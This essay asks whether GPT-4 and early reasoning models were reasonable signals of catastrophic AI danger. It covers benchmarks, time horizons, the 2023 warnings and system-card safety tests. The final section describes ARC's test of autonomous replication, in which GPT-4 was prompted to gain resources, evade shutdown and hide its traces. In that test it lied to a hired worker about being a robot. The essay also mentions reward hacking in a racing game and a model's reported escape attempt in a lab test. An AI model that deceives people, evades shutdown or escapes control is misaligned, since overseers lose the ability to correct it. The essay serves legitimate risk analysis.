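# Whether GPT-4 and Early Reasoning Models Were Reasonable Signals of Catastrophic Danger

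## The models, the dangers and the question to be judged

In March 2023 the San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, which is a program that writes text in reply to text. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their biggest experiments. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others thought these warnings were hype. The Washington think tank Brookings recounts both appeals in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) and takes the sceptical side. It considers such dangers far off and asks policymakers to address more urgent harms first. By then the argument had revived because OpenAI and its competitors had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a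 problem at length before answering.

No AI catastrophe has happened since, and the models have become far more capable. Each side can cite that record in its favor. Whether the alarm was reasonable depends on which model people were reacting to, what they feared from it and what anyone could have known at the time.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company trained the model on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the words before it. Training adjusted the model's 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The model writes by adding a likely word, then predicting again from the longer text. On familiar subjects GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, but it also made mistakes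 such as describing fires burning under water. It could translate and answer questions a little, though it had not been trained specifically for either task. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it at first released only a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that it planned to release the full model within a few months.

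GPT-4 began with the same next-word training on a much larger scale. OpenAI then used people's ratings of its answers to steer it towards helpful replies and away from harmful ones. According to the company's launch page, *GPT-4*, the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had used models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text, but it acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Much of the later worry arose because a developer could know that the next model would be better without knowing what it would be able to do.

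OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first public reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts on its answer at once, a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of thought, in which it can break the problem into steps, find mistakes and try other approaches. OpenAI trained o1 to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had published little about the details. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's general model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics exam, while o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning, and also when the finished model had longer to work on each problem. Developers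 now had a way to improve models that did not depend on training larger ones on more text.

OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December 2024 and had made it public by April 2025. Anthropic, a rival company, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. By November 2026, public models were rapidly improving at the skills needed for AI research and development, and their abilities were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

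### What the tests measure

Most figures for a model's ability come from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. MMLU, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they become less useful over time because questions leak into the training text and scores bunch near the top. Scores on leading benchmarks often bunch this way within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. A high score is also weaker evidence of ability at real work than it seems. When o1 beat people with doctorates on a set of science questions, OpenAI warned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects.

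The time horizon was an attempt at something easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. Its staff time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, run an AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the model's chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since P equals one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 0.8, and it is much shorter. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes and its 80% horizon about 37 seconds. For GPT-2 the 50% figure is some two seconds. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put o3 at around 110 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion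 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Nobody arguing about GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 had these numbers, because the measure did not yet exist.

The time horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, though people often misread it as how long a model can run unattended. That person is a capable newcomer to the project, who takes longer than someone who knows it well. The original tasks are also tidy, with answers that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. When METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers to score, the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for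 a model hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the increase from GPT-4 to o3 falls within that easier range, so it probably looks steeper than it was.

Did reasoning models bring a capability jump, meaning a rise larger than the earlier trend would have predicted? *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that several measures sped up at about the time these models arrived in 2024. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about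 every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. Greenblatt read this as somewhat faster progress with no very large jumps. The two findings are compatible if progress sped up without any single release rising far above the trend.

Because none of these numbers measures danger, researchers try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with an AI model than without it. In the cleanest design, they randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model, then compare results. If 20% of the internet-only group and 30% of the group with the model complete a laboratory protocol correctly, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model may do very well on a virology benchmark and still give a novice little uplift, because the novice lacks materials and laboratory skills.

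Tests measure existing models, while most warnings are about later ones, so probability forecasts matter too. Some forecasts come from domain experts, such as specialists in AI or virology. Others come from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many unrelated questions. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of what well-informed people expected before the results came in.

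### The dangers people had in mind

Catastrophic danger here means a real chance of mass death or of humans permanently losing control. Fraud, biased hiring software and fake videos do real damage but fall outside this definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a harm catastrophic when it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery is still possible, and existential when recovery is not possible. That distinction matters little to the argument over GPT-4.

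Biological misuse is the danger that researchers can describe most concretely. Making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic takes knowledge, skill, equipment and materials, and few people have all of them. Grey and Segerie worry that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one determined person could do what used to take a team of experts. They similarly worry that a model able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them could let a small group attack a country's banks or critical infrastructure. The same skill also helps defenders, which makes the net effect harder to predict.

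Loss of control does not require a malicious user. The argument for this danger starts from the difficulty of telling a system exactly what one wants. Brookings describes a program that was trained to collect points in a racing game and learned to drive in circles picking up points instead of finishing the race. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. If it were also better than people at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to correct it. The argument depends on all of these steps, and critics dispute each one. Brookings accepts that the problem of specifying goals is real and unsolved, but in July 2025 it judged that systems capable enough to make the problem deadly were remote.

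A race could make the other dangers worse. Companies and governments that fear falling behind leave less time for testing, and even a harmless release can frighten rivals into hurrying. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release might speed up the field. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would both reduce this effect.

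### Three claims inside one warning

"GPT-4 is dangerous" can mean at least three things, and people who say it do not always tell their listeners which.

A warning of catastrophic danger may be a claim about the model itself. A hypothetical example is "If OpenAI releases GPT-4, someone with no training could use it to start an epidemic." Good uplift trials that found little or no benefit from the model would count against this claim, provided the testers had removed the model's refusals and worked hard to get the best out of it. So would years of wide use, by people with all sorts of motives, without such an event. This kind of claim is the easiest to refute, and it weakens quickly as people gain experience with the model.

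A claim about successors might be that "GPT-4 shows that a model able to guide a novice through building a virus could arrive by 2027." Showing that GPT-4 cannot do this does not refute the claim, since the speaker already accepts it. Evidence against the claim would be the trend in model capabilities levelling off, or models still failing tests of this ability at the end of 2027. The claim needs a date because without one the speaker can always answer that the dangerous model is the next one, and no evidence could count against the claim.

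The precautionary claim is that companies should test every new model from GPT-4 onwards for help with weapons, even though GPT-4 itself probably gives none. Because this is a claim about what to do, a few years without serious harm do not refute it. Better objections would be that the burden of testing outweighs the harm it could plausibly prevent, that the tests would not catch the danger, or that companies could just as well start later because safeguards take only weeks to build. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it withheld GPT-2. It wrote that it was not sure this was the right decision "today", but believed the field would eventually need norms about what to publish. It also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model could at most delay the danger.

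The case for precaution depends on how likely the danger is, but it doesn't require agreement on a specific probability. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack they consider unlikely, because the consequences would be so grave. They also point out that two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably disagree about precautions, because they have different objectives and tolerate different risks.

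### Reasonable and borne out

A warning was reasonable if it fit the evidence available to a careful person at the time, including the gaps in that evidence. It was borne out if later events matched it. Suppose someone predicted in March 2023 that AI would do day-long software tasks by the end of 2026, and gave as their reason that a chatbot had claimed to be conscious. The prediction came true, but it was unreasonable because the chatbot's claim was no evidence for it.

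The opposite case, a reasonable expectation that turns out wrong, is more common, and Greenblatt's account of 2025 gives an example. Greenblatt wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Expecting eight hours by August would have been badly wrong but not foolish. The error would have been mostly one of timing, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about fourteen and a half hours by February 2026.

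Reassuring claims have to meet the same standard. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and concluded that plenty of time remained. By November 2026 Newsroom America was reporting a METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Brookings did have respectable support for its doubts. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But four months earlier Kwa and colleagues had published their finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and anyone could have extended that trend. Given the evidence that summer, it was reasonable to doubt that the danger was near, but much less reasonable to be sure there was plenty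 of time.

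## Establishing what was actually claimed about GPT-2 and GPT-4

People who think AI researchers raise false alarms often start with GPT-2. They say that OpenAI declared the text generator too dangerous to release in 2019 and released it later that year, and that nothing terrible happened. They tell a similar story about GPT-4 and the appeals of 2023. Both stories depend on what people said at the time, and the original texts are short enough to check.

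### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The abuses it feared, such as fake news, impersonation and spam, are all everyday harms. Nothing in the announcement concerns mass death or machines escaping human control, and OpenAI did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

That phrase spread through the press. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, soon published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, mentions a flurry of coverage on how AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release". Because the phrase refers to danger without mentioning spam, someone who reads it today, after years of public argument about extinction, will easily take it for a failed early prediction of catastrophe.

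OpenAI made this misreading easier. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Everyone else got a version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size. Reporters could describe impressive samples and the company's fears, but hardly anyone could check either. EFF, a digital rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to the company hinting at dangers without backing them up. Many academic critics thought the claimed risk was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

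OpenAI moved to a staged release in May 2019. It published a version about a quarter of the full size, then one about half the size in August, and meanwhile let selected partners study the complete model. According to the summary in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's August report on this work contained evidence for both sides. The partners confirmed that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. But OpenAI had found no malicious use of the available versions, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

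OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could produce convincing fakes, but there was no sign during six months of partial release that people were using it to deceive. That is a weak test, since OpenAI had not yet released the most capable version. By the time it did, other developers had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer do much to protect anyone. OpenAI had continued the staged release anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

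In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI therefore made a modest claim about the model itself, limited to everyday harm, and a stronger case for precaution. It also hinted at successors. OpenAI's charter had predicted that safety concerns would eventually lead the company to publish less, and the company wrote that GPT-2 might be the beginning of this. OpenAI recorded that Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, also declined to release the large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of a similar one. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision, arguing that AI research can progress sustainably only if researchers consider misuse before they release a model.

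### What OpenAI and Miles Brundage made of it in 2025

The dispute over GPT-2 resumed in March 2025, after OpenAI published a post about its approach to safety. The company wrote that it had mistakenly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden leap. Developers who expect a leap have to practice on weak systems, because they will have no gradual progress to learn from. OpenAI wrote that this was why it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

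Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and one of seven people credited with writing the 2019 announcement, replied that none of the caution rested on such a belief. As Nolan reports, he called the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy of releasing systems, learning from how people use them and refining the safeguards. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company.

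The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive. OpenAI justified its decision by what people might do with GPT-2 and similar tools, and wrote nothing about a sudden leap. The company is right that the decision was partly practice, since it called the decision an experiment and hoped the lessons would help developers of "future powerful models", but wanting practice doesn't mean it expected a leap. Brundage's account is also slightly oversimplified. In February 2019 the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review treated the staged release in May as a revision of the original stance.

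Brundage cared about the history because he feared that if OpenAI treated its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, it would come to demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding any model back. A company with that rule would wait for proof that a model was dangerous before acting on an argument for precaution, and by then the precaution might be too late.

### The appeals of spring 2023

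Four years after GPT-2, the concern had shifted from spam to the future of civilisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, calls on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter describes existing systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 among its evidence, but gives no date for anything worse.

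The Future of Life Institute soon explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not cover systems already on the market, which suggests that it did not think GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe. The institute did cite present dangers, including a pre-release test in which GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a captcha. But its main assumption was that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people expected, and it conceded that it might be wrong about this.

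So the letter argued for precaution on the basis of a claim about GPT-4's successors. Its tone gave readers some reason to think it claimed more. Its questions ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation, without indicating which of these might be years further off than the others. It also called for the pause to start "immediately". A pause that begins just above GPT-4 implies that the next model up might be dangerous enough to be worth stopping. Developers have since released many stronger models without a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence against the implied claim. A halt can be reasonable when the chance of disaster is a few per cent, and at those odds most halts will turn out to have been unnecessary.

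A signature on the letter is also weak evidence of what the signatory believed. Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them fully agreed with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. His central claim, published in TIME on 29 March, was that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that does not care will use their atoms for something else. People would have no more chance of resisting it than a ten-year-old has of beating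 a top chess program. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure here would leave no one alive to learn from it. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

GPT-4 hardly figures in this argument. Yudkowsky brought it up mainly in an aside on machine consciousness, where he agreed that current systems were probably just imitating talk of self-awareness. He did not name a year for the disaster, but he wrote that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing, and he described the grief of parents who see a daughter lose her first tooth and think she will not grow up. Children lose that tooth at about six, so the remark suggests a fear of disaster before roughly 2035, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

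His policy demands were far more drastic than the institute's. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of large computer clusters, and a cap on training power that would fall over the years. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added a note denying that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first. The falling cap might eventually have reached models no stronger than GPT-4, so his call for precaution extended beyond later generations.

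The article has a serious weakness as a prediction, because Yudkowsky offered no test for when an AI counts as too powerful. He can say that any model that kills nobody was not powerful enough, and if a more powerful model does kill everyone, nobody will be left to confirm that he was right.

The shortest appeal was a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it on 30 May. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most severe concerns, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement does not mention GPT-4 or any other model, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the risk to "advanced, future AI systems". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis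 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman was selling GPT-4 at the time, so he is unlikely to have meant that it posed an imminent risk of extinction. The statement is so brief that people could sign it while disagreeing about the size of the risk, its date and the remedy. Its brevity also means that only extinction itself could show whether the signatories were right.

### Hinton's dates and Christiano's percentages

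Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, came closer than these groups to treating GPT-4 as a signal of danger. He left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* reports that he had changed his views after seeing what large language models, especially GPT-4, could do. The Decoder quotes him saying he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". According to Analytics India Magazine, he cut this estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

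Hinton did not think the dangerous system had arrived. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he says that chatbots were not more intelligent than people "right now" but "soon may be". He thought GPT-4 far exceeded any person in general knowledge but fell short in reasoning, and he expected fast improvement. Apart from GPT-4's scores, he worried that many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share what they learn at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had found out. Bengio cited the "unexpected acceleration" of AI systems as a reason for signing the pause letter. Both men were making claims about GPT-4's successors and used GPT-4 as evidence of how fast AI was improving.

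Hinton's wording varied from one interview to the next. Fortune (2023) reported that he described the models as already "very close" to human intelligence. Musto (2023) reported for Fox News that he said human-level AI was "maybe only five years away", and that there was a serious danger it would acquire bad motives and take control. He told the BBC that developers should not stop, because the benefits would outweigh the risks in the shorter term and China would gain a big lead if America paused. Yet AI Business quotes him as saying that stopping might be "quite sensible" for anyone who took the existential risk seriously. These remarks are compatible if he thought a halt was desirable in principle but impossible in practice, though journalists could quote him in support of either position.

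His dates are for when AI would overtake people, not for a disaster, and he gave no probability of disaster that spring. He later put the chance of AI taking over at 10% to 20%, which he called "just a wild guess", according to PPC Land.

The most quoted figure came from Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions and left in 2021. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) reports a podcast interview from April 2023 in which he gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. He also put the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level at about 50-50.

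The two numbers measure different things. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out a breakdown that Christiano gave in writing:

- AI takeover: 22%, half of it (11%) in cases where most humans die
- most humans die for other reasons linked to AI, such as a more destructive war: 9%
- humanity ruins its future in some other way during rapid change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia: 15%

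These add up to 46%, which is where the "50-50" comes from. Outcomes in which most humans die account for only 20 of those 46 percentage points. The estimates cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano also warned that the numbers were rough, and that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed risk estimates from well-known figures. Christiano was already at 10% to 20%, Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%. Because Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates predate the release, they were not a panicked response to GPT-4, and they are not evidence that the model itself was alarming.

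Christiano's timelines were also fairly relaxed. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If those dates refer to roughly the same kind of AI as his risk figures, and the risk is the same whenever it arrives, the chance of a takeover by AI that someone builds before 2030 is

0.15 × 0.22 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. On his own numbers, then, he would have been very surprised by a takeover before the end of 2026. Its absence does almost nothing to tell his view apart from that of someone who puts the risk at zero.

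### The sceptics' claims

Sceptics who thought the fuss over GPT-2 was overblown in 2019 were making a claim about the model itself, and they were mostly right on the evidence available that year.

In 2023 the best-known sceptic was Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Bove reports that LeCun called it "utterly impossible" for AGI to develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight. LeCun, too, was making a claim about later systems and gave no date. His certainty needed as much support as Yudkowsky's. Years without such an event don't provide it, because they are as consistent with his claim as with the view that the event is possible and has not happened yet.

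LeCun was answering Perry Metzger, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who thought deeply superhuman AI was likely. Metzger expected it to be years or decades before such a system could revolt against its makers, who would probably have time to steer it. His timing overlaps with Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years. Metzger expected developers to correct problems as they appeared, but Hinton was not confident that anyone could control a system more intelligent than its makers.

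More radical sceptics argued that computers might never match human intelligence, because they cannot interpret the experience of living. None of the sceptics had to show that GPT-4 was harmless, since none of the prominent warnings that spring had called it catastrophic.

### A search for predictions that failed

Famous statements may be more careful than ordinary ones, so other people could still have made many failed predictions. In December 2024, Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems keep coming out and "keep not ending the world". Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns, searched for such predictions that month and wrote up the results in early 2025.

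Hastings-Woodhouse first examined five examples of the accusation, from social media, a newsletter, a podcast and an opinion article in Forbes. None of the accusers cited a specific prediction that had since proved false. Their evidence included calls for regulation, which they treated as predictions that disaster would follow without it. She then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that events had refuted, and none of the replies contained one.

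The replies did turn up some embarrassing claims. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download. Someone else recalled that StopAI, a protest group, had once warned that every model above 10^23 operations risked sudden human extinction, demanded that they all be deleted, and later removed the claim from its website. Hastings-Woodhouse could not confirm this but found it believable, and called it the most straightforward case of crying wolf.

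She classed The Future Society's limit as a regulatory proposal set too low, not a failed prediction. I think that is too lenient. Saying that a class of models could threaten humanity's existence is a factual claim about those models, and if the class includes a model that people were already running on their own machines, the claim applies to that model too. It looks wrong for models at the bottom of the range.

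An open call on social media is also weak evidence that no failed predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged that her followers leaned towards her side of the debate, and people delete posts that later look wrong. Her standard also excluded exaggeration that stopped short of a prediction, and there was some of that. One of the researchers behind a laboratory experiment on an Anthropic model complained that a popular account had made it sound as if the model had tried to escape outside a test, though other readers thought the account's summary was fair. The search does show that several people who made the accusation in public had no failed prediction ready to cite, and that a direct request did not produce one.

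The table lists the main claims chronologically. The entries for The Future Society and StopAI rely on Hastings-Woodhouse's account.

| Speaker | Date | Exact claim | Kind of claim | Can it be scored yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on GPT-2 | February 2019 | "concerns about malicious applications" | The model itself (everyday harm only) and precaution | Partly. OpenAI had found no malicious use by August 2019, before the full release |
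| Academic critics, in Nolan | 2019 | The misuse risk was overblown | The model itself | Mostly right for 2019 |
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Precaution, based on successors | No. It gave no date or probability |
| Yudkowsky, in TIME | March 2023 | "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" | Successors and precaution | No. He gave no date and no test for "too powerful" |
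| Christiano, in Bove | April 2023 | "10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" with many or most humans dead | Successors | No. The clock starts when AI makes human labour obsolete |
| LeCun, in Bove | April 2023 | Overnight emergence of dangerous AGI is "utterly impossible" | Successors | No. Only the event itself could refute it |
| Metzger, in Bove | April 2023 | AI able to revolt is probably years or decades away | Successors | Consistent with events so far |
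| Hinton, in BBC | May 2023 | Not more intelligent than people now, but "soon may be" | Successors | Not fully. His range of 5 to 20 years ends in 2043 |
| Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk "should be a global priority" | Precaution | No. It states a priority and predicts nothing |
| The Future Society | 2023 | Models above 10^23 operations could pose an existential risk if misaligned | The model itself, successors and precaution | Looks wrong for the bottom of the range |
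| StopAI (unconfirmed) | Before 2025 | Every model above 10^23 operations risks extinction | The model itself and precaution | Looks wrong for the models of the time |

Roose and Hastings-Woodhouse can both be right, because he was describing how audiences react and she was checking what the speakers had said. Someone who heard in 2023 that laboratories must stop at GPT-4, and who has used several stronger models since, will naturally feel that the warning failed. The speakers are partly responsible for that impression, because they gave no dates. This made their warnings nearly impossible to refute and left listeners unsure how long to wait before losing patience. Hastings-Woodhouse did set a deadline. She wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, or by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf.

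## Checking what safety tests showed at each release

On the day GPT-4 was released, there was little evidence for judging it except OpenAI's system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar documents for their reasoning models. The developer chooses the tests, grades most of them and decides what to publish, so a system card is evidence from an interested party. It also records what the company knew when it chose to release the model.

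### GPT-4 and the replication test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Between those dates, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity tried to make the model fail or misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Some of them used early versions with few safeguards, so their results show what the model could do before OpenAI had fully trained it to refuse harmful requests.

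The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, ran the test most directly relevant to catastrophic danger. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which meant getting money, renting computers, copying itself onto them and making itself hard to shut down. A system that could do all this might spread beyond its makers' control even if it was less intelligent than they were.

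GPT-4 only produces text, so ARC connected it to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and returned the results. The program ran on a cloud server, with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model. This setup let GPT-4 execute code, use a browser, reason step by step in writing and hand tasks to fresh copies of itself. Each copy was another run of the same program, since ARC did not have GPT-4's parameters and the model had no way to take them. ARC told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. The test therefore measured whether GPT-4 could do these things on request, not whether it would try to do them unprompted.

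The researchers first asked the model for plans and judged whether those plans could plausibly work. They then had it attempt individual steps, such as using the money in a cryptocurrency wallet to rent and set up a server, tricking a particular person (a volunteer or ARC staff member) into giving up a password, installing an open-source language model on a new machine, and hiding its traces on the machine it was already using. A researcher supervised each action. When the model failed, the researchers sometimes fixed its mistake and let it continue, to see whether it had been one error away from success or would soon fail in some new way.

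In the same test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a captcha, the incident that the Future of Life Institute cited after its pause letter. The worker, whom ARC had found through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, asked half-jokingly whether the customer was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and the model wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 could evidently invent a useful lie when the truth might have made it fail the task. But this fell far short of running a fraud alone, because ARC had set the task and one of its researchers was copying the messages into the chat by hand, ready to take over if they became unpleasant.

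GPT-4 failed at the task as a whole. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The company published no success rates for the individual steps, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had narrowly failed or never come close.

ARC also could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training on a particular kind of task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

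Three days after the launch, ARC's testing team, which later became METR, posted more about its methods in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). It followed with a full study of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *ARC Evals new report*, the team's summary, concludes that casual users who could not fine-tune the tested versions were highly unlikely to get them close to autonomous replication, which supports the original verdict. But the team also found that the fine-tuning developers do for unrelated reasons can make a model significantly better at such tasks. Routine improvements might therefore give a released model abilities that ARC's versions lacked, which is a good reason to test the version people will actually use.

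Some readers thought the test was reckless because ARC had given an untried model access to the internet and to a member of the public who did not know it was an AI. They wanted such work done on an isolated machine. Christiano replied in an online discussion that testing GPT-4 was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than deploying it, and that training GPT-5 was riskier still. He thought underestimating a model was more dangerous than an accident while testing one. His comparison is hard to fault, since customers were about to connect GPT-4 to the internet without supervision. But he was only ranking the risks, and all of them could be tiny. The ranking fits his other statements that spring, which also placed more of the danger in GPT-4's successor than in GPT-4.

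Christiano described the tests as practice for the organisations involved and did not think they were yet convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities. That seems about right, because the reassuring result came from a first attempt with important parts missing.

### Weapons, hacking and the advice on delay

OpenAI's red teamers also examined whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI expected this to be most useful to people without scientific training, because the model could find obscure public information and explain it simply. But the answers were often too vague to use or contained errors that would have delayed an attacker. Long answers were the least accurate. The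 red teamers could not get the model to design a new biochemical substance.

This early attempt to measure uplift was rather loose. OpenAI did not report how many people or questions it involved, and the red teamers did not estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model. Saving a few hours of reading helps someone trying to make a weapon, but those hours are a small part of the work.

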